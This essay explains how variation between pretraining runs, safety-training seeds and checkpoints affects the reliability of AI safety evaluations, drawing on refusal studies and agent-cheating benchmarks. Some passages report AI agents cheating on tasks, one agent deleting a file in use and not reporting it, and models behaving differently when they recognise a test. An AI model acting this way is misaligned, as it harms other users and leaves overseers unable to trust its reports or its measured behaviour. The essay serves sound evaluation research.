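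Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training. They first fine-tuned each model on 866,138 example conversations, 110,800 of them about safety, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They ran this training twice on each base model, with two seeds that set only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, almost ten million responses in all. An automated judge, WildGuard, labeled the refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

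### Which prompts a model fails on

To see whether two models fail on the same prompts, Chang and colleagues correlated their failure rates across the 3,212 prompts. Twenty responses measure each rate imprecisely, so even two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. A correction that Spearman proposed in 1904 removes this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

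Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. A reliability measures how well a model's failure rates would agree with those from a fresh set of 20 responses, and can be estimated by comparing one half of the responses with the other. In the recipe the team studied most closely, reliabilities were around 0.945. Two models built on one base model had an observed correlation of 0.930, and dividing by 0.945 gives 0.984.

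The table gives the corrected correlations over all 150 models. For prompts on which one model fails at least nine times in ten, the last column shows how often the other model does too.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 58.7% |

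A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Before collecting the data, Chang and colleagues predicted that the corpus would matter at least as much as the run, but the run mattered more in all 25 recipes. Every pair from the same pretraining run had a correlation of at least 0.966, while no pair from two runs of the same recipe exceeded 0.857.

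The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. The team took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched every remaining model to the run whose pattern it most resembled. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 random prompts, matches were still correct 98% of the time. Identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, with 24 of 50 matches correct.

Testing one model is therefore a poor guide to the weak points of the next, even if nothing about the training has changed. About 1,200 of the prompts follow one of 91 templates. Two models from the same pretraining run have the same worst template, the one they fail on most often, in 67% of pairs. For models from different runs of the recipe, the figure is only 27%.

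The corpus has a small effect partly because many of the suite's corpora, which fall into five families, are differently filtered versions of the same text. The most heavily filtered corpus, which keeps only the top 3% of documents by an educational-quality score, correlates with the others at just 0.647. A more varied set of corpora would probably have shown a larger effect.

### How often a model fails

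Chang and colleagues also averaged each model's failure rate over all prompts. They attribute 49% of the variance in this average across the 150 models to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. The recipe seems to matter most for the average failure rate, though it hardly affects which prompts a model fails on.

These shares have wide 95% intervals: 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the safety-training seed. The data therefore do not establish that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run.

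Much of the recipe's share of the variance comes from one heavily filtered corpus. Models trained on it failed 66% of the time by the judge's count, and the next highest recipe average was 58%. The standard deviation between recipes is 3.5 percentage points across all 25 and about 2.1 points without that corpus. If the other two variances stayed the same, leaving it out would lower the recipe's share to roughly 28% and raise the pretraining run's to about 45%.

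The shares also depend on the judge. Before any correction for the judges' errors, switching from WildGuard to Qwen3Guard lowers the recipe's share from 51% to 23% and raises the pretraining run's from 31% to 49%. One possible reason is that a judge makes more mistakes on some recipes' answers than on others, which would look like a difference between recipes. The team tested WildGuard for this and found no sign of it, but with only about 16 human-labelled responses per recipe, the test could have missed a large difference.

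### Why the two questions have different answers

The difference follows from the earlier model with both runs and prompts. A correlation across prompts is unaffected by a run's overall shift $a_i$, because adding the same amount to every failure rate leaves a correlation unchanged. Averaging over prompts keeps $a_i$, while the thousands of deviations $c_{ij}$ on single prompts largely cancel.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of both. In the main recipe, the variance of failure rates across prompts is 0.122, or about 0.115 after removing sampling noise. The pretraining run accounts for a fraction 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173 of that 0.115, or 0.020, so a new run typically moves the failure rate on a single prompt by $\sqrt{0.020}$, or 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other entries in the right-hand column.

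| Source of variation | Standard deviation of the average failure rate (points) | Standard deviation on a single prompt, beyond that (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.5 | 6 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 14 |
| Safety-training seed | 2.1 | 4 |

A new pretraining run makes a model much worse on some prompts and much better on others. If these changes were independent from prompt to prompt, the average over 3,212 prompts would change by only about a quarter of a point. The 2.7 points in the table are a separate shift that affects many prompts in the same direction. A new corpus produces a slightly larger shift of this kind but much smaller changes on individual prompts. Chang and colleagues do not explain this difference.

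A stable average can therefore hide large changes. In the main recipe, the average failure rates of twelve models from three pretraining runs all lay between 46% and 51%, but models from different runs correlated at only about 0.81. The runs are nearly interchangeable for claims about the overall failure rate on a broad set of prompts, but not for claims about a particular kind of request.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

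Models from one pretraining run share both a seed and a set of pretrained weights, and either could explain why they fail on the same prompts. To separate these explanations, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. Each repetition took about four days on eight GPUs.

After the same safety training, the three runs that shared a seed correlated with one another at 0.844 on average. In the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. If the seed were responsible for the differences between runs, the repetitions should have matched the original almost perfectly.

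Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because a GPU can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. In a short experiment with identical seeds and code, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after one training step. Such differences grow over a full run. By the end of training, the first repetition was 94% as far from the original run as a run with a different seed is.

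The small advantage of 0.030 may be overstated. The three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.824 with the two runs that had other seeds, which reduces the advantage to 0.020. On harmless prompts, same-seed runs were slightly less alike than runs with different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

The team also pretrained two models that each combined the initial weights of one released run with the data order of another. Pairs that shared only the initial weights and pairs that shared only the data order both correlated at 0.822, while pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The 95% intervals for the differences extend less than 0.01 either way, but they reflect only the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues instead left out one base model at a time, the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05. The partial repetitions alone cannot rule out a moderate effect, but the full repetitions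 make one unlikely, since sharing both the initial weights and the data order added so little.

Prediction loss behaves similarly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment with 300-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to tell the three figures apart, but varying either one alone seems to produce nearly the full spread.

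The unit of analysis for a safety claim is the finished run, not its seed number. A developer who retrains from the recorded seed without making every calculation deterministic gets a new model that needs its own tests. It also becomes less obvious what population the runs come from.

### How many runs do several safety-training seeds count for?

Safety training takes far less compute than pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours and one round of safety training took about 30. A team that wants three models to test will therefore be tempted to repeat only the safety training on one base model. The three models are then nested within one pretraining run, like repeated measurements from one machine.

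Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance between pretraining runs of a recipe and $\sigma_P^2$ the variance between safety-training seeds on one base model. With $n_B$ base models and $n_P$ seeds on each, the estimate of the recipe's average failure rate has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}.$$

For a single model, Chang and colleagues estimate a standard error of 3.44 points, which is a variance of 11.8. Splitting this in proportion to the 32% and 19% shares gives about 7.4 for the pretraining run and 4.4 for the safety-training seed. Adding seeds on one base model shrinks only the 4.4, so the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{7.4}$, or 2.7 points. Using three pretraining runs with one seed each divides both parts by three and lowers the standard error to 1.99 points.

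The correlation between the average failure rates of two models from one pretraining run is $\rho$ = 7.4/11.8 = 0.63, where all the models are from the same recipe. This gives the effective number of runs, meaning the number of separately pretrained models that would estimate the recipe's average equally well. For $n$ safety-training seeds on one base model it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

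| Pretraining runs | Safety-training seeds on each | Standard error (points) | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.11 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.98 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 1.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.79 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 12.0 |

Two or three safety-training seeds on one base model therefore count as little more than one run. They add even less when the question is which prompts a model fails on. In that case, models from one pretraining run share over 90% of what distinguishes them from other models trained with the same recipe, so even unlimited seeds would count as only about 1.1 runs.

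The nesting also causes a team to underestimate its own uncertainty. Suppose a team repeats the safety training three times on one base model and calculates the usual t-interval. The spread of the results is about 2.1 points, which suggests a standard error of 1.2, but the true standard error for the recipe's average is almost 3. If the variation is normally distributed, the nominal 95% interval contains that average only 78% of the time. The same interval is correct for a claim about repeating the safety training on that base model, because the base model is then part of the recipe.

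The floor of 2.7 points is an estimate too. Chang and colleagues put the difference between the two variances at 3.1 squared points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.9. With the total variance fixed at 11.8, that interval corresponds to a floor of 2.4 to 3.1 points. The floor also depends on what is measured. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, pretraining runs differ by 4.1 points, so repeating the safety training would help even less.

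Extra safety-training seeds can still be an efficient use of compute for a team that already has several pretraining runs. Going from one seed to four on each of three runs would lower the standard error from 1.99 to 1.69 points and take about 285 GPU-hours, including testing. Adding a fourth pretraining run instead would take almost three times as many GPU-hours and lower the standard error to 1.72 points.

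Researchers in other fields plan experiments in the same way. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trains reinforcement-learning agents with 30 seeds and separates the variance between seeds from the variance between test maps and from evaluation noise. It uses the term "D study" for choosing a design based on these estimates.

*GSLM2* (2026) describes a nested case in speech models, where an encoder that turns sound into units is pretrained first and a language model is then trained on those units. The paper estimates that the encoder's pretraining accounts for between 67% and 98% of the variance from training, depending on the benchmark. That is a larger share than the pretraining run accounts for in the average failure rate for refusal, so repeating only the later stage would help even less with these speech models.

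### One model per recipe

A standard error of 3.44 points is about as large as the real differences between recipes, which have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes using one model of each is risky. Chang and colleagues made all 10,800 such comparisons and checked them against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single-model comparisons put the wrong recipe ahead 23.4% of the time.

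Reversals made up 45% of comparisons between recipes whose six-model averages differed by less than one point, 14.8% when the averages differed by at least two points, and 0.6% when they differed by at least eight.

A simple calculation indicates how much more runs would help. Suppose that both the recipes' true averages and the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and SE. The chance that a comparison has the wrong sign is then

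$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}}.$$

With one model per recipe, this gives about 25%, close to what the team observed. Three pretraining runs per recipe would lower it to about 16%, so roughly one comparison in six would still put the recipes in the wrong order. Twelve runs would lower it to about 9%.

Researchers still use the one-model design. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares social bias across the same 25 corpora, using a single billion-parameter model per corpus, all trained with the default seed. It examines ten pretraining seeds only for a different family of models. The refusal results cannot show how many of its comparisons between corpora would reverse with other seeds, because bias may vary more or less between runs than refusal does.

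### The judge's errors

WildGuard counts far too many responses as failures. Two members of Chang and colleagues' team labelled a sample of responses from all 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. They confirmed only 53% of the failures it had flagged, though it had missed hardly any real ones. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, so a claim about the absolute level of safety based on the uncorrected rate would have been wrong by a factor of almost two.

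The judge may exaggerate the correlation between models from the same pretraining run, because they write nearly identical responses and it may make the same mistake on both. To check this, the two annotators labelled 1,200 responses from four models, built on two base models with two safety-training seeds each. The uncorrected correlation was higher when models shared a pretraining run, by 0.156 using the annotators' labels and by 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same responses.

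The interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference does not come entirely from the judge. But the judge could have inflated it considerably, and the check involves only two pretraining runs. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, mostly because they drew the line between refusing and answering harmlessly in different places.

### Other safety data and other sizes

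The finding that the pretraining run matters more than the data applies only to pretraining data. Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources and repeated the safety training on the main recipe's three base models. Among the new models, sharing a pretraining run again raised the correlation, this time by 0.178.

Two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on the old safety data and one on the new, correlated at only 0.558. The team had predicted more than 0.811, the usual figure for two different runs with the same safety data. Average failure rates in this recipe also fell from 49% to 25%, as scored by the judge. Changing the safety data therefore altered both the pattern and the frequency of failures more than a new pretraining run did. The recipe matters a great deal if it includes the safety data, as it should for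 a claim about a safety method.

The team also repeated the comparison with smaller models from the main recipe. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The effect is clear at all three sizes, but these figures do not support a forecast for larger models. The two smallest sizes failed 78% and 70% of the time on average, which leaves less room for differences between prompts. When the judge scored responses for harmful content instead of the absence of a refusal, the effect grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.165.

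Chang and colleagues computed the intervals for the repeated runs, the smaller models and the second set of safety data by resampling prompts while keeping the models fixed. Those intervals support fixed-effects inference about the models tested, but they don't measure the kind of uncertainty a developer faces. Each of these comparisons also rests on three to five base models from one recipe. The results for all 25 recipes are better supported because their intervals come from resampling the recipes together with the runs inside them, but every model still belongs to one family and went through one kind of safety training.

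Today's leading models are far larger, and repeating the design at their scale would be very expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that used about 15,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Seventy-five such runs would take more than a million GPU-hours before any safety training.

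## Several checkpoints of one run, and released models

A team that cannot afford more training runs can test more checkpoints of one run, but the scores will be repeated measurements of that run. Fine-tuning often takes several epochs, or passes through the data, and it is easy to save the weights after each one. Five epochs then yield five models and five scores. All five models began from the same initial weights and learned from the same examples. If chance in the first epoch made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, the later checkpoints probably inherited that tendency.

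### How many runs do several checkpoints count for?

Suppose that scores vary across runs of a recipe with variance $\sigma^2$ at every checkpoint, and that any two checkpoints of one run have correlation $r$. The average over $k$ checkpoints of one run then has the variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r].$$

An average over $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs would have the variance $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

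$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r},$$

the formula that also applied to several safety-training seeds on one base model. With five checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of runs is 5/4.2, or 1.19.

| Checkpoints of one run | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| 28 | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

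The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, however many checkpoints a team tests. Neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other more than distant ones, but the formula still holds if $r$ is the average correlation over all pairs. If neighbours correlate at 0.9 and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, the average over five checkpoints is 0.81, and the five together count as 1.17 runs.

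A team with only one run cannot estimate $r$. Its five checkpoints might all score close to 4% because every run of the recipe does, or because this run happened to settle there early and stay. The team would need other runs to tell these cases apart.

Treating the checkpoints as separate runs can produce an interval that is far too narrow. Suppose that runs differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, that $r$ is 0.8 and that the recipe's average stays constant over training. One run's checkpoints will scatter by only about 1.3 points, and the usual 95% t-interval from five of them will extend about 1.7 points on either side of their mean. But the true standard error of that mean, as an estimate of the recipe's average, is 2.7 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the interval contains the recipe's average only 42% of the time.

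The same correlation makes checkpoints useful for studying change during a run. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's removes anything that shifts all of the run's scores equally. The difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which in this example gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 points for checkpoints from two different runs. Checkpoints can therefore show whether refusal was still declining when training stopped, or whether it fluctuated so much that stopping an epoch earlier would have given a noticeably different model. However, another run may follow a different trend from the one observed in a single run.

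### Thirty runs with five checkpoints each

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 checkpoints to see how reliably this known side effect can be measured.

They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. For every combination of model and data, they trained with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints from 20 runs. The other 50 checkpoints came from ten runs in a further experiment with Llama.

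For a claim about a recipe, the study therefore has five runs per recipe. Fraser and colleagues do not report how strongly the checkpoints of a run correlate. If the correlation were 0.8, a recipe's 25 checkpoints would provide about as much information as six independent runs.

Each checkpoint answered 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and an automated judge decided whether it had fulfilled each one. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. The team tested every model at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so differences between runs come from training. At 0.7, random word choice adds to those differences.

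Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially above the base model's level in all four combinations of model and data. If it did so in each of the 20 runs, the method for bounding typicality applies. At 95% confidence, harmfulness would then rise in at least 86% of runs, averaged over the four recipes, or at least 55% for any one recipe considered alone. Counting the 100 checkpoints as independent would raise the first bound to 97%, even though there are still only 20 runs.

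The size of the increase was much less certain. The score varied most for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs and tested at temperature 0.7, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. That is probably too high for the other cases, since their ranges were narrower. With 440 requests, random variation in the responses could account for a standard deviation of at most 2 points.

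With a spread of that size, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by 5.5 points, and a researcher could easily mistake that gap for the effect of a safeguard. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single-run results for five models against a more reliable estimate from five runs of one model.

In the results by epoch, checkpoints are used appropriately, to track how harmfulness changes during training. Earlier studies disagreed about whether training beyond the first epoch makes the damage worse. In this study, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its elevated level. Each point on the curve is an average over five runs, so the trend does not depend on a single seed.

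In the additional experiment, Llama learned from its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions instead of human-written ones. This caused far less damage, which suggests that the new content weakens refusals more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than the base model, but after further training it was slightly less safe. A team that tested only the first checkpoint would have got the direction of the change wrong for the finished model, even with all five seeds.

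Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for the Llama models in every comparison, but had no discernible effect for Mistral. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with only one fine-tuned Llama might have reached a different conclusion, because the ranges across seeds overlap. This probably overstates the danger, because such a researcher would test the same model at both temperatures, and much of what is peculiar to that run would affect both scores.

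Harmfulness did not increase in every model. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own interface, harmfulness fell below the base model's level. They suspect that OpenAI applies additional safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

### Sampling seeds on fixed models

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, also reports how refusals vary with "random seeds", but these are sampling seeds, and Larsen trained no models. Each of four existing models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 configurations (four temperatures times five sampling seeds), giving 70,080 responses from four sets of weights.

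Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different decisions under different configurations, such as a refusal in one and compliance in another. Changing the temperature caused part of this, but with it fixed at 1.0, 13% to 24% of prompts still flipped between seeds. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% flipped, perhaps because of rounding differences on the GPU. Decisions were least stable where it is unclear what counts as harmful. For one model, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

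These figures matter much more for a claim about a particular prompt than for an average over all prompts. A single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again, and Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest flip rate at temperature 1.0, at 23.6% of prompts. Even if it refused each of those prompts exactly half the time, its overall refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points between rounds of testing.

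Only one of the two studies, Fraser and colleagues', can support an estimate of between-run variance. An evaluator who reads "five seeds" in a safety report needs to find out what the seeds controlled.

### One run tested many times

Most public safety results concern released models, where outsiders can test one set of weights as often as they like but have no access to any other run. A recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks scores AI agents by the share of attempts in which they cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

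*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table gives some of the results for the 20 models.

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
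|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

A company choosing an agent needs to know how the weights it will use behave. If it picks GPT-6.2 Astra, it will use the weights that Gray Swan tested, so it doesn't need to know how other runs of OpenAI's recipe would have turned out. A fixed-effects analysis is therefore appropriate, and a single run is enough because that run is the entire population of interest.

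The analysis still has to allow for the choice of scenarios. Five attempts at one scenario are repeated measurements of that scenario, just as five checkpoints are repeated measurements of a run. Astra's average of 0.8% could come from cheating once in five attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent attempts would produce. Fable 5.2 has the same average as Opus 5.5, 4.1%. If its interval is similar, the gap between Astra and Fable is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence that Astra would cheat less in other scenarios of this kind. There is little doubt that both models differ from Grok 4.7.

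### From a model to its developer's method

The claim "OpenAI's training method produces less cheating than Anthropic's" is about models that neither company has trained yet, and the tracker supports it far less well. Each model is one run of its own recipe. Anthropic's results range from 4.1% to 14.1%, and Google's from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so the order of Anthropic and Google depends on which models one compares.

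Several low scores from one developer are better evidence than one. The four lowest rates in the tracker all belong to OpenAI models. But models of one generation may share pretraining data, code, safety training and even base weights, in which case their errors are correlated in the same way as checkpoints' errors. Outsiders seldom know how much two releases share, so they cannot tell whether four models amount to nearly four independent observations or little more than one. The developer also chose which run to release, and a claim about the method would have to account for that selection.

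The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller spread between releases on its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each made 475 attempts and cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of them. Testing error alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the three models are statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%, which is about 2.3 standard errors below the OpenAI average if all attempts are independent, and fewer if attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

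AISI concludes that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That is plausible, but comparing released models cannot isolate the technique's effect, because two developers' models also differ in their data, architecture and size, and there is only one run of each recipe. A developer could test the claim by training several runs with the technique and several without it, holding everything else constant, as Han did with short and long Korean answers.

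Developers use both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier Anthropic models, knowledge of training processes, and an assessment of the covered models themselves. The argument from earlier models generalizes from a few related releases to a new one, so it has the weaknesses of a random-effects claim with a small sample. The assessment of the covered models avoids those weaknesses but can still miss problems it does not test for.

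A comparison between releases can be about the models alone, without involving the training method. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of evaluations. In that sense, the phrase compares two particular sets of weights, so one run of each is enough. It becomes a claim about training if someone credits the improvement to a new technique.

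### Snapshots before release

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Testing may begin before training has finished, in which case some of the results come from earlier checkpoints. If three checkpoints all pass, they still come from one run, so they do not show that the developer's training reliably produces safe models.

How well a snapshot predicts the released model depends again on $r$. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, a test of the snapshot reduces the uncertainty about the final weights to

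$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 3 points, that is 1.8 points for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.9 points for a correlation of 0.95. The formula assumes that the developer knows how the recipe's average changes between the snapshot and the release. That change is often uncertain, since late training stages may target the behaviour that the test measures. In the experiment with self-generated Dolly answers, the average went from safer than the base model to less safe within four epochs. Testing the final weights makes the calculation unnecessary.

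An alarming result from an early snapshot is still worth publishing. It shows that the training can produce the behaviour, at least temporarily, and the developer can then check for it in the finished model. But if later training changed the behaviour, the result is not evidence of the released model's failure rate.

A system card can also report on several versions that share one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has stricter limits in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can access Mythos. A difference between their scores would show the effect of the safeguards and give no information about variation between training runs.

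### When a result for released weights lapses

A result for one set of weights remains valid as long as users run those weights under the test conditions, but not after further training. A company that downloads a well-tested model and fine-tunes it on its own customer-service records has made a new model, and the old score does not give the new model's harmfulness rate. Fraser and colleagues' results show that harmless data can be enough to undo much of the original safety training. The GPT-4o-mini result shows that further training can also make a model less harmful.

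A safety result also stops applying when a new version is released, even under a familiar name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade of both products ten weeks after the 5.1 system card. The 4.1% cheating rate applies to Fable 5.2 and does not carry over to 5.1 or to later versions. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the rate fell by ten points. A new version may not be an improvement, and Anthropic describes the standard safety results of Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

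When a model is replaced by one trained from the same recipe, the old result is only a prediction about the replacement. Chang and colleagues found that even repeating a pretraining run from its original seed produced a model that failed on noticeably different prompts.

Results can also fail to carry over when the weights stay the same. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure. Four models cheated more often under an instruction meant to prevent it, though with 23 attempts per model and condition, some of those increases may be due to chance. A cheating rate thus depends on the instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the weights, and a company whose agents work under different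 instructions should run its own test.

Being tested may itself change how a model behaves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits, in which investigators read the model's internal activity. They judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured rate of cheating will be lower than its rate in ordinary use, and repeating the same test on the same weights will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

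## Runs that differ in kind

Most of the random-effects calculations so far assume that runs scatter smoothly around one average, with large deviations rarer than small ones. Some recipes don't behave this way. Nearly all of their runs may be alike while a few are very different, like the outlier monkeys in Laurens's calculations. Or the runs may be bimodal, falling into two groups with little in between. In either case, two or three runs can give a precise but badly mistaken picture of the recipe.

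### Two unstable runs among fifty

Pythia is a public family of language models that originally had one pretraining run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total at those sizes to fifty runs, ten per size. Runs of the same size differ only in their initial weights and in how the training text is shuffled into batches.

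The runs were mostly very consistent. Accuracy on standard tasks improved at about the same points in training, and so did the models' internal representation of grammar and meaning. The team compared each finished model with the others of its size on four tasks and flagged any more than two standard deviations from the mean. It flagged only two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters.

The same two runs also had sudden spikes in training loss, which no other run showed. The team also summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their average size and variance, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers fell back into earlier ones. They began to deviate long before their scores dropped. Even so, the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final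 performance reliably.

The two-standard-deviation rule would be useless for most safety studies, because an extreme run also inflates the standard deviation. Among $k$ runs, none can lie more than $(k-1)/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.15 for three runs and first exceeds 2 at six runs, so the rule cannot flag anything in a smaller study. Even with more runs, two outliers can inflate the standard deviation enough that the rule misses both. If eight of ten runs agreed exactly and the other two were equally bad, each bad run would lie only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean.

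Two of the ten runs were unstable, or 20%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 56%. A team that picked three of the ten at random would have had a 47% chance of missing both. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used only the five odd-numbered seeds to save compute, and these happened to include one of the two unstable runs.

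Runs with similar average accuracy can also differ on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between two runs' multiple-choice answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5.

### Abilities that some runs never learn

Some of these differences are all-or-nothing. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the same Pythia models a repetition task, in which the model sees a sequence, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next item. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten runs never learned the task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did, including the two unstable runs. A run that looks like an outlier on average accuracy can therefore be normal on a particular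 ability, and the reverse is also possible.

The ability usually appeared suddenly, when the model acquired the attention pattern the task requires, such as attending to the earlier copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted that pattern into a checkpoint from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared in that checkpoint too. This suggests that intermediate cases are rare because a model has almost none of the ability without the pattern.

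Larger models can also fail in this way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses five Pythia seeds for a task in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. One of the five never learned the task, even after full training.

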